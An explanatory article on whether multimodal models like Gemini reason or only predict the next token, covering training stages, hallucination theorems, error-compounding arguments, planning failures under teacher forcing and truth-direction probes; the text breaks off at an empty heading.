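# Do multimodal models like Gemini reason, or only predict the next token, and how could we tell?

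## What Gemini is and what the question asks

Gemini is a family of AI models from Google DeepMind. The models are multimodal, meaning they take in text, images, sound and video, and they answer mostly in text. Like the large language models behind ChatGPT and Claude, they learn to predict the next small piece of a text in the first and longest stage of training. Researchers have long disagreed about what this training can produce. Some hold that a system built to continue text can only produce plausible continuations, true or not. Others hold that continuing text well enough, across enough subjects, requires working out what the text is about.

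Part of the dispute is about facts. A good deal of it is about what the words "prediction" and "reasoning" cover.

### Tokens and generation

A language model reads and writes tokens. A token can be a short word, part of a longer word or a punctuation mark. In a multimodal model, an image patch converted into numbers can also serve as a token. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of text tokens. Gemma 4, an openly downloadable Google model, has about 262,000, according to NVIDIA's catalogue entry for one version, *gemma 4 26b a4b it* (2026).

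Given some text, the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a fixed formula turns the scores into probabilities. The formula raises *e* to each token's score, then divides the result by the sum of these exponentials over all the tokens. Suppose the text is "The Eiffel Tower is in" and the vocabulary has only three tokens, "Paris", "the" and "France", with scores of 5, 3 and 2. The exponentials are 148.4, 20.1 and 7.4, which add up to 175.9, so the probabilities are about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04.

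The software around the network then draws one token, usually at random in proportion to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Most of the time it draws "Paris". About one time in nine it draws "the", and the network runs next on "The Eiffel Tower is in the". With a realistic vocabulary, the new probabilities might favour "heart" or "centre", and the probability of "Paris" would drop to almost nothing. If "heart" gets 0.3, the chance of the continuation "the heart" is 0.11 × 0.3, or roughly 3%. An answer of a thousand tokens takes a thousand rounds. The loop never goes back to delete a token, though the model can write a correction later.

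No step in this loop checks whether the sentence is true. The model usually picks "Paris" because its score is high, and the loop runs the same way whether that score comes from a stored fact about a tower or from two words often appearing together.

### Pretraining and post-training

The scores depend on the network's parameters, which are billions of numbers set by training. In pretraining, developers run the network over an enormous collection of existing material and adjust the parameters so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. After pretraining, the network continues whatever document it is given. If someone asks it a question, it may well produce more questions instead of an answer, because many documents that contain one question are lists of them.

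Post-training turns the model into an assistant. *Gemini 2.5* (Gemini Team, 2025), Google's technical report on that generation of models, describes three stages. Supervised fine-tuning uses examples of instructions paired with good responses. Reward modelling trains a separate model to score responses, partly from human preferences. In reinforcement learning, the main model produces its own responses, and training strengthens the behaviour that earns high rewards. Some of the rewards were "verifiable", meaning that a program can check the result, such as the answer to a sum or whether a piece of code runs.

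The prediction stage also varies between models. The smaller Gemini 2.5 models learned by distillation, in which a small network learns to predict tokens by copying a larger network's probability estimates. In the Eiffel Tower example, ordinary pretraining on a document that continues with "Paris" pushes the network's probabilities towards 1 for "Paris" and 0 for every other token. Distillation pushes them towards the larger model's probabilities of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. Storing a probability for every token in the vocabulary takes a lot of space, so the Gemini Team kept only a limited number of them at each position.

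### The Gemini models

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) describes the model as a sparse mixture-of-experts transformer. A transformer is a network that passes tokens through a stack of layers, and in each layer it can use information from other tokens to process each one. "Mixture of experts" means that parts of the network come in many parallel copies, called experts, which have different parameters. A small learned router sends each token to a few of these experts. "Sparse" means that the rest are not used for that token. This lets a developer build a very large model but run only part of it for each token.

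Google does not publish the corresponding figures for Gemini, but those for Gemma 4 give a rough idea of the proportions. NVIDIA's entry for Gemma 4 lists 30 layers and 128 experts, with 8 experts and one shared expert active for each token. About 15% of the parameters are active at a time, or 3.8 billion out of 25.2 billion. Despite the name, an expert is just a block of numbers, and nobody assigns it a subject.

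Google DeepMind pretrained Gemini 3 Pro on web documents, code, images, audio and video. For post-training, the model card lists instruction data, human preferences and reinforcement learning data, including material on multi-step reasoning and theorem-proving. The card also lists hallucinations as a known limitation. These are confident statements that are false or lack support in the input.

| Model | Announced | What Google introduced or disclosed |
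|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 | December 2023 | First version, multimodal from the start |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | February 2024 | Inputs of up to 2 million tokens; answers immediately |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | December 2024 | First experimental model to write out reasoning before it answers |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | That "thinking" stage built in for all kinds of task |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | Optional Deep Think mode for hard problems |
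| Gemini 4 Argon | September 2026 | Text, images, video, audio and PDFs in, text out |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | October 2026 | Gains in software engineering and cybersecurity |

Google first showed Argon to a small group of cybersecurity partners on September 30, nearly a year after Gemini 3 (Mills, 2026, *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*). General access followed on October 13. Google also limited access to Carbon at first, and Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced its wider release on November 10 in *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*. Google released two cheaper models, Hydrogen and Neon, later that month.

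Much less is public about what is inside them. When Google announced Carbon, it had released no technical report or parameter count and had not said whether Argon's architecture was new (Franzen, 2026, *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot*). The mixture-of-experts description is therefore firm for Gemini 3 Pro but a reasonable guess for Gemini 4. Franzen also reported that Carbon, which came within a month of Argon, scored 59 to Argon's 50 on a broad index of capability from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, but hallucinated more than Argon on a test of factual knowledge.

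### Three meanings of "beyond next-token prediction"

Someone who says that Gemini goes beyond next-token prediction might be talking about its output, its training or its internal computation. People often switch between these meanings, and the answer is different for each.

In terms of output, Gemini apparently produces text by drawing one token after another. The Gemini Team describes the thinking stage as tens of thousands of extra forward passes (runs of the network) before the response. Text diffusion models instead start with a block of blank or scrambled tokens and revise many positions at once over several passes. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists one from June 2026, DiffusionGemma, and NVIDIA's *DiffusionGemma 26B A4B IT* (2026) gives its base model as Gemma 4.

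Gemini's training plainly goes beyond next-word prediction, since reinforcement learning rewards whole responses for being correct or pleasing a rater, regardless of whether they match existing text. The description "only trained to predict the next word" fits Gemini's pretraining but has not fit the finished product for years.

The remaining issue is computation, or what the network does internally to arrive at its probabilities. It might match surface patterns, look up memorised passages, or build a representation of the situation and work forward from that. It might do all of these on different questions. This is the most important part of the dispute, and the other two answers don't settle it.

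For example, imagine two programs that add two-digit numbers and print the result one digit at a time. One looks up the answer in a table of all 8,100 possible pairs, and the other does column addition and carries the one. Both always give probability 1 to the correct next digit, so both are perfect next-token predictors, and you can't tell them apart by watching them add two-digit numbers. If the table program printed the whole answer at once, its output would go "beyond next-token prediction", but it would still be looking up the answer in a table. By the same reasoning, a model's way of writing, whether Gemini's or DiffusionGemma's, is no evidence of whether it reasons.

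In probability theory, the probability of any text equals the probability of its first token, times that of the second given the first, times that of the third given the first two, and so on. A mathematician writing a proof also has, at each point, some distribution over the next word. So "it predicts the next token" describes a format that fits every writer, and does not specify what process produces the probabilities.

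Generating text one token at a time limits how much computation goes into each token. A network with 30 layers can do only so many steps in sequence before it outputs a token, so a long calculation may not fit into a single pass. Writing down intermediate results lets the model continue the calculation in later passes. We can't infer from this limit what kind of computation the model is doing.

Training that rewards correct answers strengthens both sound methods and shortcuts that happen to give correct answers on the training problems, so changing the reward in this way doesn't show whether a model reasons.

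### What counts as reasoning

Reasoning can be defined as reaching an answer through intermediate steps that depend on the evidence given, affect the answer, and carry over to unfamiliar cases. A model could fail to meet this definition in ways we can observe, which makes it more useful than some definitions that decide the question in advance. If reasoning requires consciousness or an intention to get at the truth, no output from Gemini could show it, while high benchmark scores are enough if reasoning means giving good answers to hard questions.

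Suppose a user gives Gemini a bar chart of a company's sales and asks which year sales doubled. The model writes that sales were 20 in 2021 and 40 in 2022, and answers 2022. If these steps depend on the chart, redrawing it so that sales double in 2023 instead should change the figures the model writes. A model that still answers 2022 was guessing, perhaps from the wording of the question or from what it knows about the company.

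The steps also have to affect the answer. Replace the written 40 with a 25, let the model continue from there, and the conclusion ought to shift, or the model ought to notice the mismatch with the chart. If it still answers 2022 without comment, the written steps were decoration, and something else fixed the answer. (That something might be a perfectly good internal calculation. The test catches steps that do no work, and the steps on the page are only the easiest ones to get at.)

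The two adding programs differ in whether they work on unfamiliar cases. For the chart, the equivalent would be reading it correctly even if the axis ran downwards, the units were invented, or the company didn't exist.

This definition is fairly easy to meet. The column-addition program meets it within arithmetic, and some readers will feel that a definition that includes a pocket calculator misses what they care about. The calculator lacks breadth, which comes in degrees, so it is better to ask how far the reasoning carries over than whether it carries over at all. The definition counts a model as reasoning if it misreads a bar in a chart and then works correctly from the misreading to a false answer, but it excludes lucky guesses. People would also fail parts of this test, since they often settle on an answer first and find the steps afterwards.

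### Who holds what

Almost everyone agrees on how these models produce output, so the dispute is over what a network can learn from prediction and how far that learning generalizes.

The best-known sceptical phrase, "stochastic parrot", comes from a 2021 paper by the linguist Emily Bender with Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. They used it to describe a language model as a system that stitches together forms of language from its training data "without any reference to meaning". The claim is about what text alone can supply. Bender remains as sceptical in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), where she classifies language models as "synthetic media generating machines" and argues that the term "artificial intelligence" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. Salvaggio (2026), in *🎯🦜*, a close reading of the parrot analogy, calls it "increasingly contested"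 and notes that Bender and Mitchell both published updates on it in 2026.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, argues that errors accumulate when a model generates one token at a time. If each token has a small chance *e* of leaving the set of correct answers, an answer of *n* tokens stays correct with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. At one error per thousand tokens, a thousand-token answer stays correct about 37% of the time. This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the model never recovers from one. The Gemini Team's results count against the second assumption, because Gemini 2.5 became more accurate on mathematics, coding and science tests when allowed to write more thinking tokens. LeCun also thinks machines need to learn a model of the physical world, largely from video and other sensory data, and in late 2025 he left Meta to start a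 company based on that view.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has called these models "autocomplete on steroids". Since the 1990s he has argued that neural networks generalise well near their training data and unreliably away from it. In 2025 he extended the argument to models that write out their reasoning. This is the easiest sceptical position to test, because it predicts where models will fail.

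On the other side, Geoffrey Hinton, who shared LeCun's Turing Award, agrees that these models predict the next token but rejects the "only". "To predict the next word you have to understand the sentences," he told *60 Minutes* in 2023. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, made the same argument that year, saying that predicting the next token well means understanding the reality that led to it. Both claims concern what a demanding enough training task forces a network to compute. Sutskever has since qualified his view heavily, saying in November 2025 that current models generalise "dramatically worse than people". Marcus had been saying something similar, although the two draw different conclusions from it.

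Google DeepMind states in its product descriptions that Gemini reasons. The Gemini 3 Pro model card introduces the series as "natively multimodal, reasoning models". *Gemini 4 Argon for Robotics* (Rao, 2026), a post on Google's developer blog, reported that Argon scored 87% "using pure reasoning" on ERQA, a set of questions about physical and spatial problems, ahead of every other frontier model. That score is the share of answers that were correct, which can't by itself establish that Argon reached them by reasoning.

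## Why predicting the next word does not require truth

A process can turn out correct answers without aiming at correctness, and sceptics think pretraining is a process of this kind. Their case starts from the loss, the number that pretraining tries to make as small as possible. For a text of *T* tokens, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, write it as

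*L* = −(1/*T*) × Σ log *p*(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁)

Here *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and the sum runs over all the tokens in the text. With natural logarithms, a token given probability 1 adds nothing to the sum, one given 1/2 adds 0.69, and one given 1/100 adds 4.6.

Statisticians call this quantity cross-entropy. Averaged over all the data, it is the sum of the data's entropy, which measures how unpredictable the text is, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the real frequencies. No model can change the entropy. The divergence is zero when the probabilities and frequencies match exactly and positive otherwise, so the loss is lowest when the model reproduces the distribution of its data. The formula contains only tokens from the data and probabilities from the model, and has no term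 for whether a sentence is true.

### When the myth is more common than the fact

Bats can see, but suppose that of 100 training documents containing the words "Bats are", 60 continue with "blind" and 40 with "not blind". If nothing else in the documents helps predict which continuation follows, a model minimizes its average loss at that position, to 0.67, by giving "blind" a probability of 0.6 and "not" a probability of 0.4. A more truthful model, which gives "not" a probability of 0.9 and "blind" 0.1, has an average loss of 1.42. Training therefore pushes the model towards repeating the myth six times in ten.

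Real models use more than two words of context. Suppose 60 of the documents are joke books and old stories, 57 of which repeat the myth, and the other 40 are zoology pages, three of which repeat it. A network that can tell the two kinds of document apart gives "not" a probability of 0.925 on a zoology page and "blind" a probability of 0.95 in a joke book, which lowers its loss to 0.23. The loss still doesn't measure whether bats can see, but it is now lower for a network that tracks where people tend to write accurately.

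### Errors from flawless data

Removing joke books from the training data would not be enough to stop a model from hallucinating. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) showed this by considering training data with no false statements and looking at facts that follow no rule, such as who ate what for lunch, where and on which day.

Some lunches in future documents will be new, meaning they never occurred in the training data. We can estimate the share that will be new by dividing the number of lunches that occur exactly once in the data by the total number of lunch reports. This estimate, which goes back to Alan Turing and I. J. Good, works because each lunch that occurs once would have been new if its document had come last.

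The argument also depends on calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she forecast a 30% chance. A language model is calibrated, in Kalai and Vempala's sense, if the statements it generates with a given probability turn up about that often in real text. Suppose half of the lunch reports in the training data describe lunches that appear there only once. About half of future lunches will then be new, so a calibrated model has to put about half of its probability on lunches outside its data. Nothing in the data separates the true ones from the false ones, and there are far more false ones. About half of the lunches the model generates will therefore be made up.

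With *n* training documents, Kalai and Vempala's simplest bound holds for at least 99% of possible training sets:

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ possible falsehoods) − 7/√*n*

The last two terms are usually tiny. The bound also assumes that statements missing from the data are, on average, equally likely to be true.

A model could avoid these errors by reciting training documents at random, but it would be badly calibrated because it would give no probability to anything new. The bound doesn't cover facts that follow rules, such as 572 being less than 120,523, since a model can learn the rule. It also doesn't cover the titles of published articles, which usually appear in many places. Kalai and Vempala conclude that invented references must have another cause, such as limited model capacity.

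### Generating is at least as hard as classifying

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, widened the argument by comparing two jobs: producing valid statements, and labelling statements as valid or invalid. Let *V* be the set of valid statements and *E* the set of plausible errors. The labelling test draws half its examples from real (and accurate) text and half at random from *E*. Any language model can take this test: label a statement "valid" if the model's probability for it exceeds 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of errors. If *m* is the share of examples that this rule mislabels, then

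error rate ≥ 2*m* − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

Here δ is the difference between the share of the model's output and the share of real text that the rule labels valid. It measures miscalibration at one threshold. It should be small after pretraining, because otherwise rescaling the model's probabilities would lower the loss.

The proof splits twice *m* into two parts, the share of real text labelled invalid and the share of *E* labelled valid. Each error labelled valid has a probability above 1/|*E*|, so the model generates these errors at least as often as their share of *E*. The share of real text labelled invalid differs by at most δ from the share of the model's output labelled invalid. The output labelled invalid consists of errors and at most |*V*| valid statements, each with a probability of at most 1/|*E*|. Adding the two parts gives the bound.

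A birthday has 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so |*V*|/|*E*| is about half a percent. If nothing in the data bears on the date, labelling is close to a coin toss, so *m* is close to one half and the bound on errors is close to 100%. For a mixture of known and obscure people, Kalai and colleagues recover the earlier result that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the data, a pretrained model should get at least 20% wrong. Their exact theorem subtracts some corrections, and with 100 million training examples and perfect calibration, it guarantees an error rate of at least about 18%.

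Kalai and colleagues tried the question on a real model by asking DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's own birthday, to be given only if known. In three attempts it produced three different dates, all wrong. (DeepSeek-V3 had been through post-training, so this illustrates the problem without testing the theorem.)

The proof does not depend on tokens or on writing from left to right. It applies to any model that fits a distribution, including one over images as well as text, so a diffusion model trained on the same data would face the same bound. Pretrained models make up birthdays because they imitate the distribution of text from limited data, not because they generate one token at a time, as is usually assumed.

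Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) go further in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* and call hallucination inevitable for all language models. In their main proof, they list every model and every question, then define the "correct" answers so that the first differs from the first model's answer to the first question, the second from the second model's answer to the second question, and so on. Every model therefore gets at least one question wrong, though the answers were defined to make this happen. A second proof uses the halting problem, which shows that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will ever stop. Neither proof allows a model to decline to answer.

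Kalai and colleagues allow models to abstain and reach the opposite conclusion, that hallucination is inevitable only for pretrained models. A system that combines a database of known answers with a calculator, and outputs "I don't know" to everything else, never hallucinates. It would be of limited use as an assistant, but it shows that a system can avoid asserting falsehoods even if it can't answer every question.

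### Why tests reward guessing

Post-training could teach a model to abstain, and it does reduce some errors, including common misconceptions. But Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage abstaining. They give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either an error or "I don't know". A guess with a 5% chance of being right is worth 0.05 points on average, so any guess that might be right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they checked use this kind of grading.

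They propose that test instructions should state a confidence threshold *t* and that each error should cost *t*/(1 − *t*) points. An answer with a probability *c* of being right is then worth *c* − (1 − *c*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) on average. This is above zero exactly when *c* is greater than *t*. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 0.5, 3 points for 0.75 and 9 points for 0.9. (Kalai and colleagues print 2 for the middle case, which doesn't fit their formula.)

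To see how the best policy changes, imagine a model that faces 100 questions and judges its own chances accurately. It is certain of 60 answers, has a 60% chance on each of another 20, and has a 25% chance on each of the last 20. Its expected scores are:

| Policy | No penalty | 1 point (*t* = 0.5) | 3 points (*t* = 0.75) | 9 points (*t* = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 77 | 54 | 8 | −130 |
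| Answer if more than 50% confident | 72 | 64 | 48 | 0 |
| Answer only if certain | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

Without a penalty for wrong answers, the policy that makes 23 errors ranks first and the one that makes none ranks last. A developer who picks the model version with the highest score in that column will choose one that guesses.

This argument is about incentives and doesn't measure how much hallucination comes from grading. Gemini 4 Carbon fits the pattern because it beat Argon on a broad capability index but hallucinated more, though a single pair of models is weak evidence. The remedy also needs a model that has a usable estimate of how likely it is to be right. GPT-4 gives some reason for optimism, since its probabilities on a multiple-choice exam tracked its accuracy well after pretraining, though less well after reinforcement learning.

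### Do errors compound?

LeCun argues that an answer is less likely to be correct the longer it gets. His formula for the chance that an answer is correct is (1 − *e*)ⁿ, where *e* is the error rate per token and *n* is the number of tokens. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* quotes his slides from September 2025, where he called this decay "not fixable (without a major redesign)". At an error rate of 1% per token, the formula gives a 500-token answer a 0.7% chance of being correct, and the chance halves about every 70 tokens. For 20,000 tokens of Gemini's thinking to stay correct at least half the time, the error rate would have to be below one in 28,000.

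Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but questions its assumptions, including a constant error rate, independent errors and no recovery from errors. Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, reports that LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview.

The result changes if the model can recover from errors. Suppose it goes off track with probability 1% at each token and, once off track, gets back with probability 10% at each token. In the long run, it is on track about 91% of the time (0.10/(0.01 + 0.10)), whether the answer has 500 tokens or 50,000. Miranda proposes fitting curves with and without recovery to the success rates of real systems, especially those with a program that checks each step, but reports no results.

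Recovering from an error only helps when the final answer matters more than the text leading to it. A model that corrects a slip in the third line of a calculation can still reach the right total. But if it puts a false date in a biography, the biography is inaccurate even if the final paragraph is correct.

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, reply to LeCun differently. They argue that only about 5% to 10% of tokens are critical, meaning that they depend on distant context, and that the others become almost free of error as the context grows. If 45 of the 500 tokens are critical and each has a 1% chance of error, the whole answer is correct about 64% of the time. But if critical tokens stay at 9% of the text, a 5,000-token answer has 450 of them and about a 1% chance of being correct, so accuracy still decays exponentially, though more slowly. The reply therefore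 depends on critical tokens making up a smaller share of longer texts. Arbuzov and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis and haven't fitted their formula to data.

Accuracy can also fall further when errors are not independent. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) describes repetitive tasks on which accuracy drops sharply, typically somewhere between 10 and 300 items, and models this as errors that reinforce one another. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) attributes mistakes on tasks with many similar tokens to imprecise attention, the mechanism by which a transformer selects which other tokens to use. In several cases, including some where the model was given the algorithm, the paper's formula for the error rate agreed with results from several models, including Gemini Flash and Gemini Pro. So a model that gets a long sum wrong may have made a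 slip while following a sound method.

The compounding argument, then, identifies a real danger in long outputs but doesn't show that they must fail.

### A planning task that training fails to teach

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, think that LeCun's argument misses a deeper problem. LeCun assumes that the model has learned to predict the next token well and makes errors only when it writes. In that case, a program that catches errors and backtracks could correct the answer. Bachmann and Nagarajan looked for a task on which prediction training fails to produce a good predictor.

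Their task uses a graph in which several arms run outwards from a central node. Suppose one arm is 7→3→9→4 and another is 7→5→1→8. The model gets the links in random order, along with the start (7) and the goal (8), and has to write the path 7, 5, 1, 8. Working forwards from 7 means choosing an arm before knowing where it ends. The path is easy to find by working backwards from the goal, because 8 comes from 1, 1 comes from 5, and 5 comes from 7.

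The trouble comes from teacher forcing, the standard practice of giving the model the correct text so far at every step of training. Once the model has "7, 5", it can predict 1 by finding the one link that starts at 5, and it can predict every later token the same way. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the "Clever Hans cheat", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from its trainer. Only the first choice, 5 or 3, requires finding the right arm. To learn that choice, the network has to put together a whole chain of steps, and getting only some of them right does not lower the loss.

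They trained several models on 200,000 such graphs, including GPT-2 and Mamba, which is not a transformer. The models fitted the training examples perfectly. On new graphs of the same shape they did no better than chance: they were right about half the time with two arms and a fifth of the time with five. When the researchers supplied a random first step, the models nearly always followed that arm to its end, whether or not it led to the goal.

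Bachmann and Nagarajan found that even small models could solve the task when trained to write the path backwards. Training models without showing them the earlier correct nodes, so that they had to predict the whole path from the graph alone, also worked on some of the easier graphs.

Later work suggests that the failure depends on the training objective. *The Factorization Curse* (2024) reports 100% accuracy with an objective that isn't tied to left-to-right order, against 50% for the standard one. Huang and colleagues made a smaller change, training models to predict one extra token ahead. These models reached 100% on two-armed graphs after half a million examples, while next-token training stayed at 50%. On a logic puzzle called 3-SAT, accuracy rose from 10% with the standard objective to 87% when models were trained to predict seven tokens ahead. All of these models still wrote one token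 at a time when tested. However, *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that extra-token objectives made models noticeably worse at predicting the next token.

Next-token training can also succeed if the task changes a little. In *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, Frydenlund (2025) got ordinary models to learn the task by masking some of the answer during training, varying the length of the arms, or sometimes asking for a node partway along an arm. Each change gives the network easier versions of the same problem to learn from, but none scaled well to larger graphs.

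In a later paper, *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) had the model memorise the links of one huge graph during training, instead of giving it a new graph each time. They then asked it for paths that it had never seen as a whole. Next-token training now worked on graphs of up to 50,000 nodes, with up to 100% accuracy on the difficult first step. The network had arranged its internal representations so that nodes on the same arm lay close together, although no training example specified this arrangement.

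Núñez-Molina, Gómez and Geffner (2025), in *From Next Token Prediction to (STRIPS) World Models*, found something similar on five standard planning problems. A transformer with one type of attention generalised well from sequences of actions alone, while versions without it failed on long sequences. Together, these results count against the general claim that next-token predictors can't learn to plan. They don't rule out the narrower claim that models can learn a shortcut in next-token training when the correct text so far makes the rest easy to predict. Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that this also happens with stories, where an author must decide the backstory before writing the opening, but they haven't tested it.

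### The octopus

Bender's objection would apply even to a predictor that never made a mistake. She and Alexander Koller published it in 2020 in *Climbing towards NLU*, a year before the "stochastic parrot" paper. They distinguish form, the visible marks or sounds of a language, from meaning, which they define as the relation between these forms and what speakers intend to communicate. These intentions usually concern something outside language, such as a window the speaker wants closed. They argue that a system trained only on form cannot learn this relation because it has access to only one side of it.

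They illustrate this with two English speakers, A and B, who are stranded on separate islands and chat through an underwater telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it becomes good at predicting B's replies to A. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering in B's place. It handles small talk well. When A reports building a coconut catapult, the octopus can reply convincingly with congratulations. Then a bear attacks, and A asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus doesn't know what bears or sticks are, and its replies don't help.

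One answer is that the octopus has too little to read. Two people chatting rarely mention bears, while the training data of a large model contain plenty of advice about them. Bender and Koller tried the bear question on GPT-2 and got nothing useful, but current models handle it easily. This doesn't settle the matter, because a sceptic can say the advice was in the data. A better test would pose a problem that no text describes.

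Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill made a more philosophical reply in 2022. They argued that much of a word's meaning lies in how its concept relates to other concepts, and that text contains a great deal of information about those relations. "Unicorn," for example, has a meaning even though there are no unicorns to point at. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen have suggested that a model's words might refer to things in the way that many of ours do. Someone who has only heard the name "Aristotle" can still talk about Aristotle because a chain of speakers leads back to him. Bender can answer that these people already have a language and intentions of their own. No benchmark will resolve this disagreement, which is about whether meaning requires a system to have its own link to the world.

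The argument also covers only systems trained on form alone, and Gemini's training includes images, sound and video.

The octopus example may show less about truth than it seems to. Even without knowing what a coconut is, the octopus could notice when a message contradicts earlier ones or when A or B takes one back. It might learn from this to sort reliable messages from unreliable ones fairly well. A system could therefore lack meaning in Bender and Koller's sense and still have a signal that correlates with truth.

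### From the loss to the network

The sceptical argument is right that the pretraining objective doesn't require truth. Pretraining can favour a popular myth over a fact, and even with flawless data it leads a calibrated model to make up some of the facts it can't infer. But concluding that the network has no signal of truth requires the further assumption that a network contains only what its loss function explicitly measures.

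This extra premise fails in simple cases. A network trained on written sums is scored only on the digits it predicts, yet it could bring its loss to zero by learning to carry the one. Noroozizadeh and colleagues trained a network only to predict the next node in a graph, and it built a map of the graph. Adam Brown, a physicist at Google DeepMind, made the general point in a debate with LeCun that The Decoder reported: evolution also follows a simple rule, maximising offspring, and has produced very complex organisms. LeCun replied that language models still lack a basic understanding of physical reality. His claim is about what the models have learned, which we can't determine from the loss they were trained on.

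Kalai and colleagues' inequality also provides some evidence against the sceptic's view, because it implies that a calibrated model that rarely errs must contain a fairly good classifier of valid and invalid statements. Rearranged, the inequality shows that *m*, the share of statements mislabelled, is at most half the sum of the error rate, |*V*|/|*E*| and δ. If a pretrained model errs 4% of the time and the other two terms add up to 1%, its probabilities must separate valid statements from invalid ones with at most 2.5% mislabelled.

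But the classifier's task is easy, because the test uses random errors and the proof assumes accurate data. On the bat documents, where the myth is common, it could well label the myth valid. To find out whether a network also distinguishes what is true from what people often write, researchers have searched its internal activity for "truth directions" that separate true statements from false ones.

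## What forms inside a network trained to predict

Researchers look for truth directions with probes, which are simple classifiers that take a network's internal activity as input. As a language model processes a sentence, each layer produces a list of numbers for every token. In one version of Meta's Llama 3.1, the list has 4,096 numbers. Researchers collect these lists for statements known to be true or false, then fit one weight for each position in the list so that the weighted sum is high for the true statements and low for the false ones. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activity. If the sum also separates true from false statements that weren't used in the fitting, the researchers have found a truth direction.

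This shows that someone with labelled examples can read a truth signal out of the network, but not that later layers use the signal to produce the output. Even if they do, the signal could still be too unreliable to work as a check on errors.

### How prediction can produce a truth signal

In the bats example, genre helped the network tell reliable from unreliable text. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a truth signal would form without such clues.

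Researchers trained small transformers on sequences of four tokens: a subject, an attribute, another subject and another attribute. One sequence might stand for "capital of France, Paris, Churchill's nationality, British". With probability ρ, both attributes are correct. Otherwise both are random, as in "capital of France, Swedish, Churchill's nationality, Oslo". One attribute can be correct and the other wrong only by chance, so the first attribute is evidence of whether the second will be correct. A network that has memorised both facts can check whether the text gives the right capital. If it does, the network can give "British" a probability close to 1.

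Suppose ρ is 0.8 and there are 512 possible attributes. A network that ignores the first half of the sequence does best by giving the correct second attribute a probability of about 0.8 and spreading the rest evenly. Its average loss on that token is 2.52 bits (the same loss as before, with logarithms to base 2). A network that can tell the two kinds of sequence apart has no loss on the truthful ones and 9 bits on the random ones, where all 512 attributes are equally likely. That averages 1.80 bits, a saving of 0.72. As the number of attributes grows, the saving approaches

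*H*₂(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

This is the entropy of the weighted coin toss that decided whether the sequence would be truthful. If a network tracks this "truth bit", uncertainty about the toss no longer adds to its prediction loss. The reduction in loss is largest, at one bit, when ρ is 0.5, and falls to about 0.08 bits when ρ is 0.99.

The simplest version of the network computed the truth bit by a kind of subtraction. When it reached the second subject, it combined its stored answer for the first subject with the negative of the attribute that actually appeared. If the two matched, they cancelled and left a small remainder. The next step in a transformer, normalisation, rescales activity to a standard size. After a match, there was little other activity, so normalisation amplified the activity favouring the stored answer for the second subject, and the network's prediction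 became confident. After a mismatch, the larger remainder made that activity relatively weaker, and the probabilities were more evenly spread. The truth signal in this small network is therefore readable, and the network uses it to make predictions.

With ρ at 0.99, the network memorised the facts within 1,000 batches of training examples. At that stage it predicted the stored attribute with near certainty, even after a false first half. The truth signal appeared abruptly at around 7,500 batches, or roughly a million examples. At about the same time, the network's confidence in the stored attribute began to fall after a false first half. The signal still formed when 999 sequences in 1,000 were truthful, but more slowly. Ravfogel and colleagues saw the same two phases, memorisation and then the truth signal, in somewhat larger transformers that they trained on ordinary English sentences, again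 pairing true statements with true ones and false with false.

All of this depends on false statements clustering together in real text. Ravfogel and colleagues checked this using a corpus of 2,913 news articles with labels for whether each event certainly happened. About 2.1% of the events were labelled "certainly false". If these were scattered at random, two events from the same article would both be false 0.044% of the time, but the real figure was 0.09%, about twice as high. This shows that denials cluster, but it is weaker evidence that false statements do, because the labels count an event as false when the text presents it as not having happened. For example, an article that correctly reports a cancelled summit contains a "false" event.

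The researchers also tested Llama-3-8B, an ordinary pretrained model, on sentences about which language a person speaks. The correct answer was about 4.5 times less likely after two false sentences than after two true ones. In the middle and late layers, a probe could separate true from false sentences with over 95% accuracy. When the researchers pushed the model's activity along the truth direction, the correct answer usually became more likely, even after false sentences. This is evidence that the direction affects a real model's output, at least for this one kind of fact.

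### Frequent answers and consistent errors

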